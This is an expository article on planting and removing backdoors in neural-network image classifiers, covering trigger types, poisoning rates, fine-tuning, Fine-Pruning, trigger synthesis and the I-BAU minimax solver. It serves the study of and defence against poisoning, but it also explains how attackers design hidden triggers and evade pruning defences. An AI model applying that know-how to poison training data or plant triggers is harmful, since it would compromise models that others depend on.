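# Minimax and two-stage methods for removing backdoors from neural networks

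## Backdoors and the task of removing one from a trained network

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input carries a secret signal, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs. Most organisations that use a large network pay a service to train it, download a finished model, or gather training data from sources they cannot check. Each of these gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor. The recipient often has no part in the training, so removing the backdoor means repairing a finished model.

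The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, and labelled the copies "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original and altered images together. Training lowers the average error over all the examples, and an easy way to lower it on the altered ones is to associate the yellow square with the speed-limit class. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary signs would have noticed nothing. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it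 note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Here the yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. In the notation of *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), a poisoned model f satisfies f(x) = y for a clean image x with true label y, and f(B(x)) = c(y), where B inserts the trigger and c gives the label the attacker wants. The attacker may need to alter very few examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 pictures of faces wearing a particular pair of sunglasses to a training set of about 600,000, and the trained model then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the target person. The share of training examples that the attacker alters is the poisoning rate. It was about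 0.01% in that attack, but most experiments on repair set it at 10%.

### What a trigger can look like

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch, usually known as BadNets after the paper, which puts the same few pixels in the same place in every triggered image. Chen and colleagues' blended attack faintly overlays a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, on the whole image. The triggered image is αk + (1 − α)x, where k is the pattern, x is the original image and α is the strength of the blend. A larger α makes the pattern easier to see and the attack more reliable, so an attacker can use a small α in the training data, where somebody might notice the pattern, and a larger one when triggering the backdoor. The low-frequency attack (LF) uses a trigger designed in the frequency domain, which varies smoothly across the image and lacks the sharp edges that reveal a patch.

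WaNet's trigger is a slight warp of the image, with no added pattern. Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse 4 × 4 grid, interpolate them into a smooth field, and warp every trigger image by that same field. In their test, human inspectors misjudged 28.0% of the images for WaNet, compared with 7.4% when the trigger was a patch. The attacker controls the whole training process and also trains the network on other random warps with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. Although the field is fixed, the change it makes to the pixels depends on the image, so no single disturbance added to every image reproduces it.

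The input-aware attack and SSBA (the sample-specific backdoor attack) give each image its own trigger. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call such triggers dynamic, and call triggers that are the same for every image static.

In a dirty-label attack, the altered examples carry false labels, so a person looking through the training data might spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack avoids this risk by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. SIG does this with faint sinusoidal stripes. The label-consistent attack (LC) also modifies the images while keeping labels that match what a person sees. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) explains that clean-label attacks work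 by damaging the information about an image's subject, which makes the trigger easier to learn than the subject. Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely test defences against clean-label attacks, though they regard them as the more realistic threat.

Attacks also differ in the labels they assign to triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, c(y) is a constant, so every class is mapped to one target label. In an all-to-all attack, each class is mapped to a different label, typically by c(y) = y + 1, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. Gu and colleagues planted an all-to-all backdoor in a network for handwritten digits, and the network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) allows for several triggers and several target labels in one model. Having several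 target labels is a problem for older defences that reconstruct a candidate trigger for each class, because they rely on the attacker targeting only a small portion of the classes.

### What the defender has, and how to score a repair

In this setting, the defender has full access to the poisoned model's weights and also has a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, called the defence data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, the defence data usually consists of 2,500 images (5% of the training set's size), which is too few to train a good model from scratch. The defender does not know the trigger or the target label and has none of the poisoned examples. Abad and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed operate after training, and they describe a trusted clean set as a standard assumption in the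 field.

Four measures recur. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, use all of them:

- Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, leaving out inputs that belonged to the target class anyway.
- Robust accuracy (R-ACC) is the share of those same triggered inputs that receive their true label.
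- The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines the first two: DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in ACC) + 1] / 2.

A repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images, so robust accuracy measures how often it gives them their true label. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, a repair cut the input-aware attack's ASR to 0.04%, but the model gave only 44.54% of triggered images their true label. The attacker could no longer control the output, but the trigger still made the model misclassify more than half of the images.

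Wei and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning, a defence explained below, to a BadNets model. ASR fell from 95.03% to 57.13%, a drop of 0.3790, and clean accuracy fell from 91.32% to 91.31%, a drop of 0.0001. DER was therefore (0.3790 − 0.0001 + 1) / 2 = 0.68945, or about 69%. This is a weaker result than it may sound, because a defence that does nothing scores 50%, and the trigger still works more than half the time after Fine-Pruning. The highest possible DER also depends on the model's ASR before the defence. Zhu and colleagues start from an all-to-all model with an ASR of 74.42%, so even a perfect repair could score no more than (0.7442 + 1) / 2, or 87.21%.

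The formula also counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero, and *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows that this affects results for under-trained models. BackdoorBench, the public benchmark behind many published scores, trains its models for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP at a learning rate that never decreases. This leaves them under-trained, so further training on clean data raises their accuracy. Xu and colleagues found the same gain in WaNet and BPP models that they trained in the same way but with almost no poison and no working backdoor, so the gain is not evidence that a backdoor has been removed. The formula hides such a gain in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for the three attacks, but in none of 25 results for five attacks whose models were trained normally.

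### Why more training on clean data often fails

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the poisoned model on the defence data alone, in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports that this eliminated a backdoor in a face-recognition network, but only reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 43.5% in a speech network and from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign network.

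Their explanation starts from a finding by Gu and colleagues, whose traffic-sign network had groups of units in its last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was present. Such a unit has output a = max(0, w·h + b), where h is the input from the layer below, w the unit's weights and b its bias. Training changes w in proportion to the gradient of the loss L, which is (∂L/∂a)·h when the unit is active and zero when it is dormant. Clean images leave a backdoor unit dormant, so fine-tuning on them does not change its weights.

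Even units that do respond to clean images barely move, because the poisoned model already classifies those images well. The error that training sends back through the network is then close to zero. Zhu and colleagues checked this on a CIFAR-10 model with a blended trigger, which they fine-tuned on 5% clean data for 100 passes. ASR went from 97.71% to 82.22%. The weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed, the gradients were tiny throughout, and they were no larger for the units most involved in the backdoor. (To rank the units, the researchers compared each one's activation on clean and triggered versions of the same images, which a real defender could not do.)

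Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the poisoning rate. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that it worked against BadNets, blended and SSBA triggers at rates of 10% and above but failed at 5% and below. With 1% poisoning, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets only from 100% to 99.83%. Plots of the networks' internal features suggest why. At 10%, the triggered images form a cluster well separated from clean images of the target class, while at 1% the two groups are mixed together. When the researchers replaced the final classifying layer with random weights, froze it, and retrained everything beneath it, ASR on the same model fell to 3.18% and clean accuracy dropped by about three points. Clean data can therefore remove a backdoor if something first forces the model away from its existing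 solution.

Min and colleagues succeeded with the blended trigger at 10%, but Zhu and colleagues failed at the same rate. The two teams used different network architectures and tried different learning rates, which may explain the conflict. The result of a later and larger test by Xu and colleagues, described below, agrees with Zhu's result.

Fine-Pruning addresses the problem of dormant units by removing them. Liu and colleagues run the defence data through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. They delete units one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as four percentage points. Then they fine-tune the remaining network. The first deletions remove units that nothing activates, the next remove units that only the trigger activates, and later ones reduce clean accuracy.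 Fine-Pruning cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 2% on the speech network. On the traffic-sign network, where the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one, the success rate after the defence was 28.8%.

Pruning depends on the backdoor using units that clean inputs don't activate, and Liu and colleagues themselves showed that an attacker can prevent this. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining units, and then restores the pruned units as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs then activate the same units. When the researchers pruned a face-recognition network built this way, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. The fine-tuning stage reduced the network's attack success rate to zero, because the shared units receive gradients from clean data.

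That rescue is unreliable, and sharing can arise even if the attacker does not try to cause it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The trigger ends up in units that also do normal work, and pruning alone never removed it when accuracy was allowed to fall by at most four points. Results for the full method vary widely even on ordinary image networks. Against the blended trigger, with the same dataset, architecture, poisoning rate and amount of clean data, Zhu and colleagues report that Fine-Pruning leaves an ASR of 8.32%, while Wei and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the first, report 99.26%. The most likely cause is a difference in how the two teams configured the pruning, but a defender who cannot measure ASR cannot tell a good configuration from a bad one.

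In the broadest recent check, Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD (which fine-tunes the model guided by a copy that has already had some fine-tuning) on BackdoorBench models at 10% poisoning. They counted a backdoor as cleared when ASR fell to 5% or less. Each of the three methods cleared BadNets in all 11 runs. Against blended, LF and two further attacks, FTrojanNN and Refool, the methods succeeded in one run out of 69. Fine-tuning did much worse against BadNets in the researchers' own set-up, which used a different training recipe and 5% poisoning, clearing it in one run out of eight.

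Training on clean examples alone does too little to change the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, and two families of methods try to change them more. Minimax methods search for the perturbation that most harms the model, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and train the model to withstand it. Two-stage methods first expose the backdoor, for example by making the model forget its normal task, and then suppress the units that carry it.

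## Backdoor removal as a minimax problem

Zeng and colleagues write the search for a stand-in trigger, and the training that makes the model withstand it, as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the n clean images in the defence data and their correct labels. θ is the model's parameters, which start at the poisoned model's values, and f(x; θ) is the model's output for an image x. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. δ is a disturbance with the same dimensions as an image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and C is the largest size the defender allows.

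The inner problem is to find the δ that raises the average loss most while θ is fixed. The outer problem is to change θ to lower the loss under that δ. Since δ has no subscript, it is a universal perturbation, meaning that the same δ is added to every image.

The limit allows a disturbance of zero, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on clean images. A model with a worst-case loss close to zero would classify the defence data correctly with or without any allowed disturbance. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, add the loss on clean images as a separate term, so that training also rewards normal accuracy directly.

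### A two-feature example

A simple example is a classifier with two input features. Half of its clean inputs are (1, 0) with label y = +1, and the other half are (−1, 0) with label y = −1. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of s, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The poisoned weights are (2, 4), where w₁ is used for the normal task and w₂ is the backdoor. The second feature is zero in every clean input, so the gradient for w₂ is zero and fine-tuning on clean data never changes w₂.

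The attacker's trigger is (0, −1), which lowers every score by 4. The score of an input from class +1 drops from 2 to −2, so the model assigns the input to −1, the target label. Its loss rises from 0.127 to 2.127. Inputs from class −1 already belong to the target class, and their loss falls from 0.127 to 0.002. The average loss therefore rises from 0.127 to about 1.065.

Suppose the defender trains against this perturbation with the correct labels. The gradient of the average loss is about (−0.44, 0.44), so one gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to about (2.44, 3.56). Two more steps move them to about (3.12, 2.89). The normal feature now has a larger weight than the backdoor, and the model labels a triggered input from class +1 correctly.

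In practice the defender has to search for the perturbation. The norm-1 perturbation that most lowers the score points directly against the weights, along (−0.447, −0.894), and gives an average loss of about 1.277. The real trigger gives a lower loss, 1.065, so a perfect search would return this perturbation instead, which combines most of the trigger with some damage to the normal feature. Training against it still works, because one step of size 1 takes the weights to about (2.26, 3.59), which reduces the backdoor weight almost as much as training against the real trigger does. The search only has to find a perturbation that overlaps with the trigger.

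### One perturbation for all images, and no target label

The objective resembles that of adversarial training, the standard defence against small changes that an attacker computes for each input at test time. But there, each image gets its own worst perturbation δᵢ, so the maximum is inside the sum. In the example, inputs from class +1 would get (−0.447, −0.894) and inputs from class −1 would get the opposite. The model would misclassify both classes, and the average loss would be 2.553, twice the value for a shared perturbation.

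The loss under separate perturbations is always at least as high as under a shared one, because each image could receive the shared one. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore describes adversarial training as minimising a loose upper bound on the harm a universal perturbation can do. Training against separate perturbations also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), by Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks reached 87.25% accuracy when trained with separate perturbations and 93.50% with a shared one, compared with 95.2% for a network trained with neither. The shared version was also more accurate under universal perturbations, at 91.8% compared with 86.1%. These networks contained no backdoors, but a fixed trigger is also one change that works on every image, so a shared perturbation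 is the closer match. Some later methods return to separate perturbations.

An attacker wants a low loss on the target label. To pursue the same aim, the defender would have to know the target label or run a search for each possible one. Zeng and colleagues instead maximise the loss on the true label, which rises whenever the model gives the true label less probability, whichever label gains it. This also covers all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger raises the true-label loss on every class without sending all images to one label.

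The drawback is that the search can return perturbations unrelated to the backdoor, such as one that hides the subject of the image. Some evidence suggests that a backdoor influences what the search finds. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also raises the loss on the true label to make adversarial examples, on a clean model and on a backdoored one, and reports that the internal features of the two sets differ significantly. However, those examples used a separate perturbation for each image.

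Averaging the loss causes two further problems. Images from the target class dilute the signal, as the inputs from class −1 do in the example. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves these images out of the inner problem when the defender knows the target, and extends the method to cases where the defender does not. Shafahi and colleagues point out that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the search could choose a perturbation just because it greatly raises the loss on a single image. They cap the loss on each image to prevent this.

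### What the norm limit includes

Zeng and colleagues measure δ by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and use a limit of C = 10 in their main experiments. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A 4 × 4 patch that turns black pixels white has a norm of √48, or about 6.9, so it is within the limit. So is a faint pattern that changes every value by 0.18. A 6 × 6 patch that turns black pixels white has a norm of about 10.4, which slightly exceeds the limit.

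If the limit is too low, the search cannot expose the backdoor. In the two-feature example, no perturbation within a limit of 0.4 changes any prediction, and the worst average loss is only about 0.31. But a high limit allows perturbations that wipe out the image. Zeng and colleagues tested limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and no limit beyond the valid pixel range, on a traffic-sign model with a watermark trigger of norm 8.739. Limits above the trigger's norm gave low ASRs, and raising the limit had little effect on clean accuracy. They therefore recommend a generous limit, though this test covered only one trigger and one dataset.

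A fixed addition cannot reproduce a warp like WaNet's, or a trigger that changes from image to image, whatever the choice of C. Even a patch is not quite a fixed addition, because the amount it changes a pixel depends on the pixel's original value. The perturbation can still be a useful stand-in for such triggers, as in the example, and Zeng and colleagues' method cut WaNet's ASR on one model from 99.62% to 10.80%. But their objective does not guarantee that the method will work on these triggers.

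### Trigger synthesis: search first, then train

Before Zeng and colleagues proposed the joint problem, several defences already searched for a trigger and then trained the model to ignore it. The best known comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. They model a trigger as a replacement of pixels:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The pattern Δ holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 overwrites it completely. For each label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and Δ that minimise

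ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is low when the model assigns the altered images to t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which keeps the trigger small, and the weight λ adjusts during the search so that more than 99% of the images still go to t.

A search of this kind finds some pattern for every label, even in a clean model. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so the mask for its target label should be unusually small. They take the median mask size over all labels, then the median distance from that median, which they multiply by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. They flag a label if its mask is smaller than the median by more than twice this amount. The test detected all six backdoored models they tried and passed all six clean counterparts as clean. In one face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it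 also flagged 23 labels that were not backdoor targets.

The repair then takes a single pass of training. Wang and colleagues usually used a clean sample equal to 10% of the training set, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of it, and kept the correct labels. They ran the same training without any trigger for comparison:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after training with the reconstructed trigger | ASR after training on clean images only |
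|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four models, which have BadNets triggers, the reconstructed trigger is clearly responsible for removing the backdoor. The reconstructed triggers were close to the originals in position and shape, though the mask for PubFig was less than a third of the original's size.

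The last two models come from an attack that designs its trigger to excite chosen units in a finished network. The reconstructed triggers were far smaller than the real ones and appeared in a different part of the image. Training with them still removed the backdoor, but training on clean images worked nearly as well, so these two models provide little evidence about whether a poor reconstruction is good enough. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that it sometimes isn't. They used the reconstructed trigger to choose which units to prune from Trojan Square. After they removed 30% of the units, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would have wrongly concluded that it had succeeded.

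Zeng and colleagues call trigger synthesis a special case of their minimax problem in which the defender solves the inner and outer problems separately. The match is loose, since Neural Cleanse lowers the loss on a guessed target label and penalises the trigger's size instead of capping it. The important difference in practice is that Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger on the original poisoned model. That trigger stays fixed while training changes the model, and the defender has to repeat the whole process to deal with any other trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label, a single round found and patched only one. Three rounds brought the ASR of all nine below 5%.

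### TABOR and DeepInspect

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) keep the mask and pattern but try to reduce false alarms. They noticed that false triggers tend to be very large, scattered across the image, or placed over its subject, and that even correct reconstructions include unnecessary pixels. They add four penalties to the search. Two discourage large and scattered triggers, a third requires the model to classify the image correctly once the trigger area is blanked out, and the fourth requires the trigger alone to produce the target label. A score based on the same ideas replaces mask size in the outlier test. The penalties depend on assumptions about the attacker, and the paper considers only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image.

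*DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, detects backdoors without clean data or access to the model's weights. It first reconstructs substitute training images from the model's confidence scores. It then trains a single generator that takes a label and random noise and produces a trigger for that label, and applies an outlier test to the sizes of these triggers. To repair the model, the defender trains it on reconstructed images that carry generated triggers but keep their correct labels. This left attack success rates between 7.4% and 9.7% on five models.

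### Few targets, many scans

All three methods look for a label that stands out, so they rely on the attacker targeting only a few. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for several labels in their traffic-sign model, and the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets. The search still reconstructed the correct triggers, and when all 43 labels were targets, training against all 43 reconstructions cut the average ASR to 2.83%. A defender can therefore skip the outlier test and patch every label.

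Searching for a pattern that sends every image to the same label does not help against an all-to-all attack, because the attacker never planted such a pattern. In Zeng and colleagues' all-to-all test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse only reduced the attack success rate from 85.02% to 82.88%, and TABOR detected no trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

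Scanning every label is slow. On the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full scan of the larger Trojan models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most of the searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. DeepInspect uses a single generator for all labels, so it was slower than Neural Cleanse on models with 10 and 43 classes but up to 9.7 times faster on the largest ones. The minimax objective avoids the scan because it requires a search for only one perturbation, however many classes there are.

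Trigger synthesis remains important for detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year US intelligence research programme. It describes trigger synthesis as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models, although the method requires heavy computation. It describes complete removal as unsolved.

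### Why simple alternation was erratic

The obvious way to solve the joint problem is to alternate between finding the worst universal perturbation for the current model and training against it. Zeng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, using Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2017 search method. ASR varied greatly across 20 runs. Within a run, it tended to fall, but slowly and erratically.

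The search is part of the problem, because the changes it makes for different images can cancel out. It goes through the images one at a time, and whenever an image still gets its original label, it computes the smallest further change that would alter the label and adds this to the running total. In the two-feature example, the input from class +1 first moves the perturbation to about (−0.2, −0.4), the input from class −1 then moves it to (0.2, 0.4), and the search alternates between the two indefinitely. Both perturbations give an average loss of about 0.36, far below the true maximum of 1.277. Shafahi and colleagues also note that this search is not guaranteed to converge.

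A poor search also undermines the training step. Alternation relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient with the worst perturbation held fixed. The theorem applies only at the actual worst perturbation. In the example, the gradient there is about (−0.26, 0.41), but a search that stopped at (0, −1) would give (−0.44, 0.44), a noticeably different direction. Zeng and colleagues also object that the theorem requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. This objection is weaker, since a version of the theorem holds without convexity if the loss is smooth and there is a single worst perturbation.

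Alternation can work with a better search. Shafahi and colleagues keep one perturbation throughout training and improve it by a single gradient step each time they update the weights. Their CIFAR-10 network reached the 91.8% accuracy under universal perturbations mentioned above, compared with 9.2% for an ordinary network. The 20 erratic runs are therefore evidence against the older search more than against alternation itself. However, Shafahi and colleagues had the full training set and 80,000 steps, whereas a defender has a few thousand images and a model that already contains a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues' solver, I-BAU, replaces the older search and accounts for how the worst perturbation shifts when the model's parameters change.

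## Solving the minimax with an implicit hypergradient

Zeng and colleagues call their solver Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, or I-BAU. Like simple alternation, it switches between searching for a perturbation and training against it. The difference is that each training step also includes an estimate of how the perturbation would change if the parameters changed. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss on the defence data when every image carries the perturbation δ and the model has parameters θ. One round of I-BAU then works as follows:

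1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take T steps of gradient ascent. Each step replaces δ with δ + α∇_δH, where ∇_δH is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation and α is the step size. Keep δ within the norm limit C.
3. Compute the direct gradient ∇_θH, which is the effect of the parameters on the loss while δ stays fixed.
4. Estimate the indirect gradient, which is the effect the parameters have on the loss by changing δ.
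5. Add the two gradients and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

The next round resets the perturbation to zero and uses the updated model. Each ascent step uses the average gradient over many images, so the perturbation does not swing back and forth as it did in the older search, which handled images one at a time. Starting from zero can fail when the data are exactly symmetrical, though real data rarely are. In the two-feature example, the gradients from the two classes cancel exactly at δ = 0, so the perturbation stays at zero.

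### How the perturbation responds to the parameters

The search runs on the current model, so the perturbation it finds depends on θ. By the chain rule, the full gradient of the loss is

∇_θH + Jᵀ∇_δH

where J is the response Jacobian, a matrix that holds the rate at which each value in δ changes as each parameter changes. The second term is the indirect gradient. Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, use the word "hypergradient" for a gradient of this kind, where the outer objective depends on the solution of an inner problem.

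To find J, suppose that the search has reached a stationary point, where ∇_δH = 0. If θ changes slightly and δ moves so as to stay stationary, the gradient remains zero throughout. Its derivative with respect to θ is therefore zero too:

H_δδ J + H_δθ = 0

H_δδ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to δ, which describes how the loss curves. H_δθ holds the mixed second derivatives. If H_δδ has an inverse, then

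J = −H_δδ⁻¹ H_δθ

This is an application of the implicit function theorem, which gives the hypergradient the label "implicit".

Computing J directly would be impractical. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 values, and the small network in the original experiments has about 300,000 parameters, so J would have more than 900 million entries. I-BAU needs only the product Jᵀ∇_δH, which it approximates with an iterative solver. Zeng and colleagues used five iterations of the fixed-point method, which treats an ascent step as a function Φ(δ, θ) = δ + α∇_δH whose output equals its input at a stationary point. The method starts with a vector q = 0 and repeatedly replaces q with ∇_δH + (∂Φ/∂δ)ᵀq. The indirect gradient is then (∂Φ/∂θ)ᵀq. Automatic differentiation can evaluate these products without writing out the Hessian.

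The solver needs only the final perturbation, whereas differentiating through the whole search would require storing every step. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that starting q from its value in the previous outer step may speed up the fixed-point method. In the analysis by Grazzi and colleagues, conjugate gradient was the most efficient solver.

### When the correction matters

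As an example, let the loss be H(δ, θ) = θδ − δ²/2, where the parameter θ and the perturbation δ are single numbers. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ²/2. The gradient of this worst-case loss is θ, so the correct gradient at θ = 2 is 2.

Suppose the search uses a step size of 0.5 and stops after moving from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The direct gradient equals δ, so it is 1.5, which is too low. At this point ∇_δH = θ − δ = 0.5, H_δδ = −1 and H_δθ = 1, which gives J = 1 and an indirect gradient of 0.5. The two gradients sum to exactly 2, the correct value. Five fixed-point iterations would give a sum of about 1.98.

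If the search had continued to δ = 2, ∇_δH would have been zero, and so would the indirect gradient, whatever the value of J. The same is true at any exact stationary point inside the norm limit. The correction therefore matters only when the search is incomplete, but the formula for J assumes that the search is complete. The formula was exact here because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, but it is an approximation for a neural network.

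Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that second-order optimisation methods tolerate an inaccurate Hessian. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) support it more directly in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*. They assume a single best solution inside the allowed region and an invertible Hessian there. The gradient's error is then at most proportional to the distance between the search's result and the best solution if the indirect gradient is left out, and to the square of that distance if it is included. The correction is therefore most reliable when the search ends near the solution, and the bounds offer little assurance when it stops far away.

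The result also does not cover cases where the worst perturbation lies on the norm limit, as in the two-feature example. At such a point, ∇_δH points straight out of the allowed region. A small change in the parameters moves the worst perturbation along the boundary, at right angles to that gradient, so the true indirect gradient is zero. I-BAU's formula ignores the boundary and will usually add a nonzero term. A large norm limit makes this less likely, because a short search from zero may never reach the boundary.

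Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the same two-part gradient for ordinary adversarial training in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. They treat the minimax problem as a special case of a two-level problem in which the attacker's objective may differ from the defender's. When the objectives differ, the indirect gradient generally does not vanish even after a perfect search, so the correction matters more. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two perturbation sizes, their method reached a clean accuracy of 68.16% (standard deviation 0.25 points over ten runs), while a fast method with a single search step reached 44.15% (standard deviation 7.27 points). This fits the idea that an implicit gradient makes training more stable, but the new method also changes the inner objective, and the networks contained no backdoors.

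### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error in I-BAU's hypergradient, and the bound shrinks as the search takes more steps. The bound applies only to the accuracy of a single gradient, so it does not show that repeated rounds remove a backdoor.

The proof adapts a result by Grazzi and colleagues for an inner problem that minimises a strongly convex loss. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl and curves upward at no less than a fixed rate in every direction, so gradient descent with a suitable step size always converges to the bottom. Zeng and colleagues also assume strong convexity, but their inner problem maximises the loss, so their search goes uphill. An uphill search on such a loss moves away from the only stationary point, which is the least harmful perturbation.

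The mismatch appears in the proof as a sign error. The derivative of δ + α∇_δH with respect to δ is I + αH_δδ, where I is the identity matrix, but the proof gives I − αH_δδ. Assuming that the loss is strongly concave in δ, like a dome, repairs the theorem. The paper introduces I-BAU as an algorithm that does not need a convex loss. That is true of the procedure, but the theorem still requires the loss to have a particular curvature.

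For many networks, the loss has the opposite shape. A network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input), divides the space of inputs into regions. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains that within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss on an image never curves downward within a region, as *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves. It curves upward in at most as many directions as there are classes. Averaging over many images can add upward curvature in other directions but cannot produce a dome. The network in the original I-BAU experiments uses ELU units, which are curved, so this proof does not apply to it. But Zeng and colleagues give no evidence that its loss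 is dome-shaped.

The two-feature example has the same problem. Its loss curves upward along the direction of the weights, (2, 4), but is flat at right angles to it, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula for J is undefined. A strong enough quadratic penalty on how far the perturbation moves from its starting point would add the missing curvature. Zhang and colleagues include such a penalty when they write one-step adversarial training as a two-level problem.

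I-BAU may work in practice because it stops the solver early. Five fixed-point iterations give the response that δ would have to the parameters over five ascent steps if the second derivatives kept their final values. This response is defined for any shape of loss, and it is a reasonable estimate of how the result of a short search depends on the parameters. But if the loss curves upward, the estimate grows without limit as the solver runs longer.

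### Does robustness carry over to new images?

I-BAU trains on a few thousand images, but the repaired model must withstand the trigger on images it has never seen. Zeng and colleagues derive two upper bounds on the probability that the model misclassifies a new image carrying the perturbation.

For a linear model, the bound is the sum of three terms. The first is the share of perturbed defence images that the model misclassifies or gets right only by a small margin. The second is 2W(χ + C)/√n, where W is the limit on the norm of the weights, χ is the largest norm of any image, C is the limit on the perturbation and n is the number of defence images. The third depends on how much confidence the defender wants in the bound and also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many images would halve the last two terms.

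The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image can have a norm of up to √3072, or about 55.4. With a weight limit of 1, a perturbation limit of 10 and 5,000 images, the second term alone is about 1.85, which already exceeds the maximum possible probability of 1.

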